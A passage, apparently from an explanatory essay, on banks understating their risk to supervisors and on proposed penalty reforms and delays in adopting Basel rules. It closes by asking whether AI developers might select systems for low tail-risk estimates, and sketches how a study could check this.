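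Begley and colleagues suggest changing the penalties instead. Supervisors could compare each bank's breaches with the average for all banks in the same quarter, which would help distinguish understatement from a shock that caused breaches at every bank. They could also make the penalty depend on how scarce capital was when the bank understated its risk, since banks gain most from understating risk when capital is scarce.

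Adoption has been slow. The EU began phasing in the output floor at 50% in 2025, and the floor is scheduled to rise to 55% in 2026 and reach 72.5% in 2030. In 2025, the EU postponed the new trading rules to January 2027, and the UK postponed its version of the wider package to the same date. US regulators proposed their version in 2023 but had not adopted it by the end of 2025.

### Deployed AI systems

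There appears to be no documented case in which developers trained or selected an AI system for a low estimate of tail risk, deployed it, and then found that its losses exceeded the estimate. This is weak evidence that the problem does not occur, because few developers would have the records to detect it.

The bank studies were possible because supervisors require banks to state their risk in advance and count the days on which losses exceed it. Researchers could also compare several banks' estimates for the same borrower, which are held in a central register. A comparable study of AI systems would need the estimate for each system at release, the estimates for the versions its developers rejected, and a count of severe failures in use. A quicker check may be to look for changes in behavior that the estimate does not record. In the subprime study, Rajan and colleagues found such a change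 in interest rates, which had come to follow the recorded facts.
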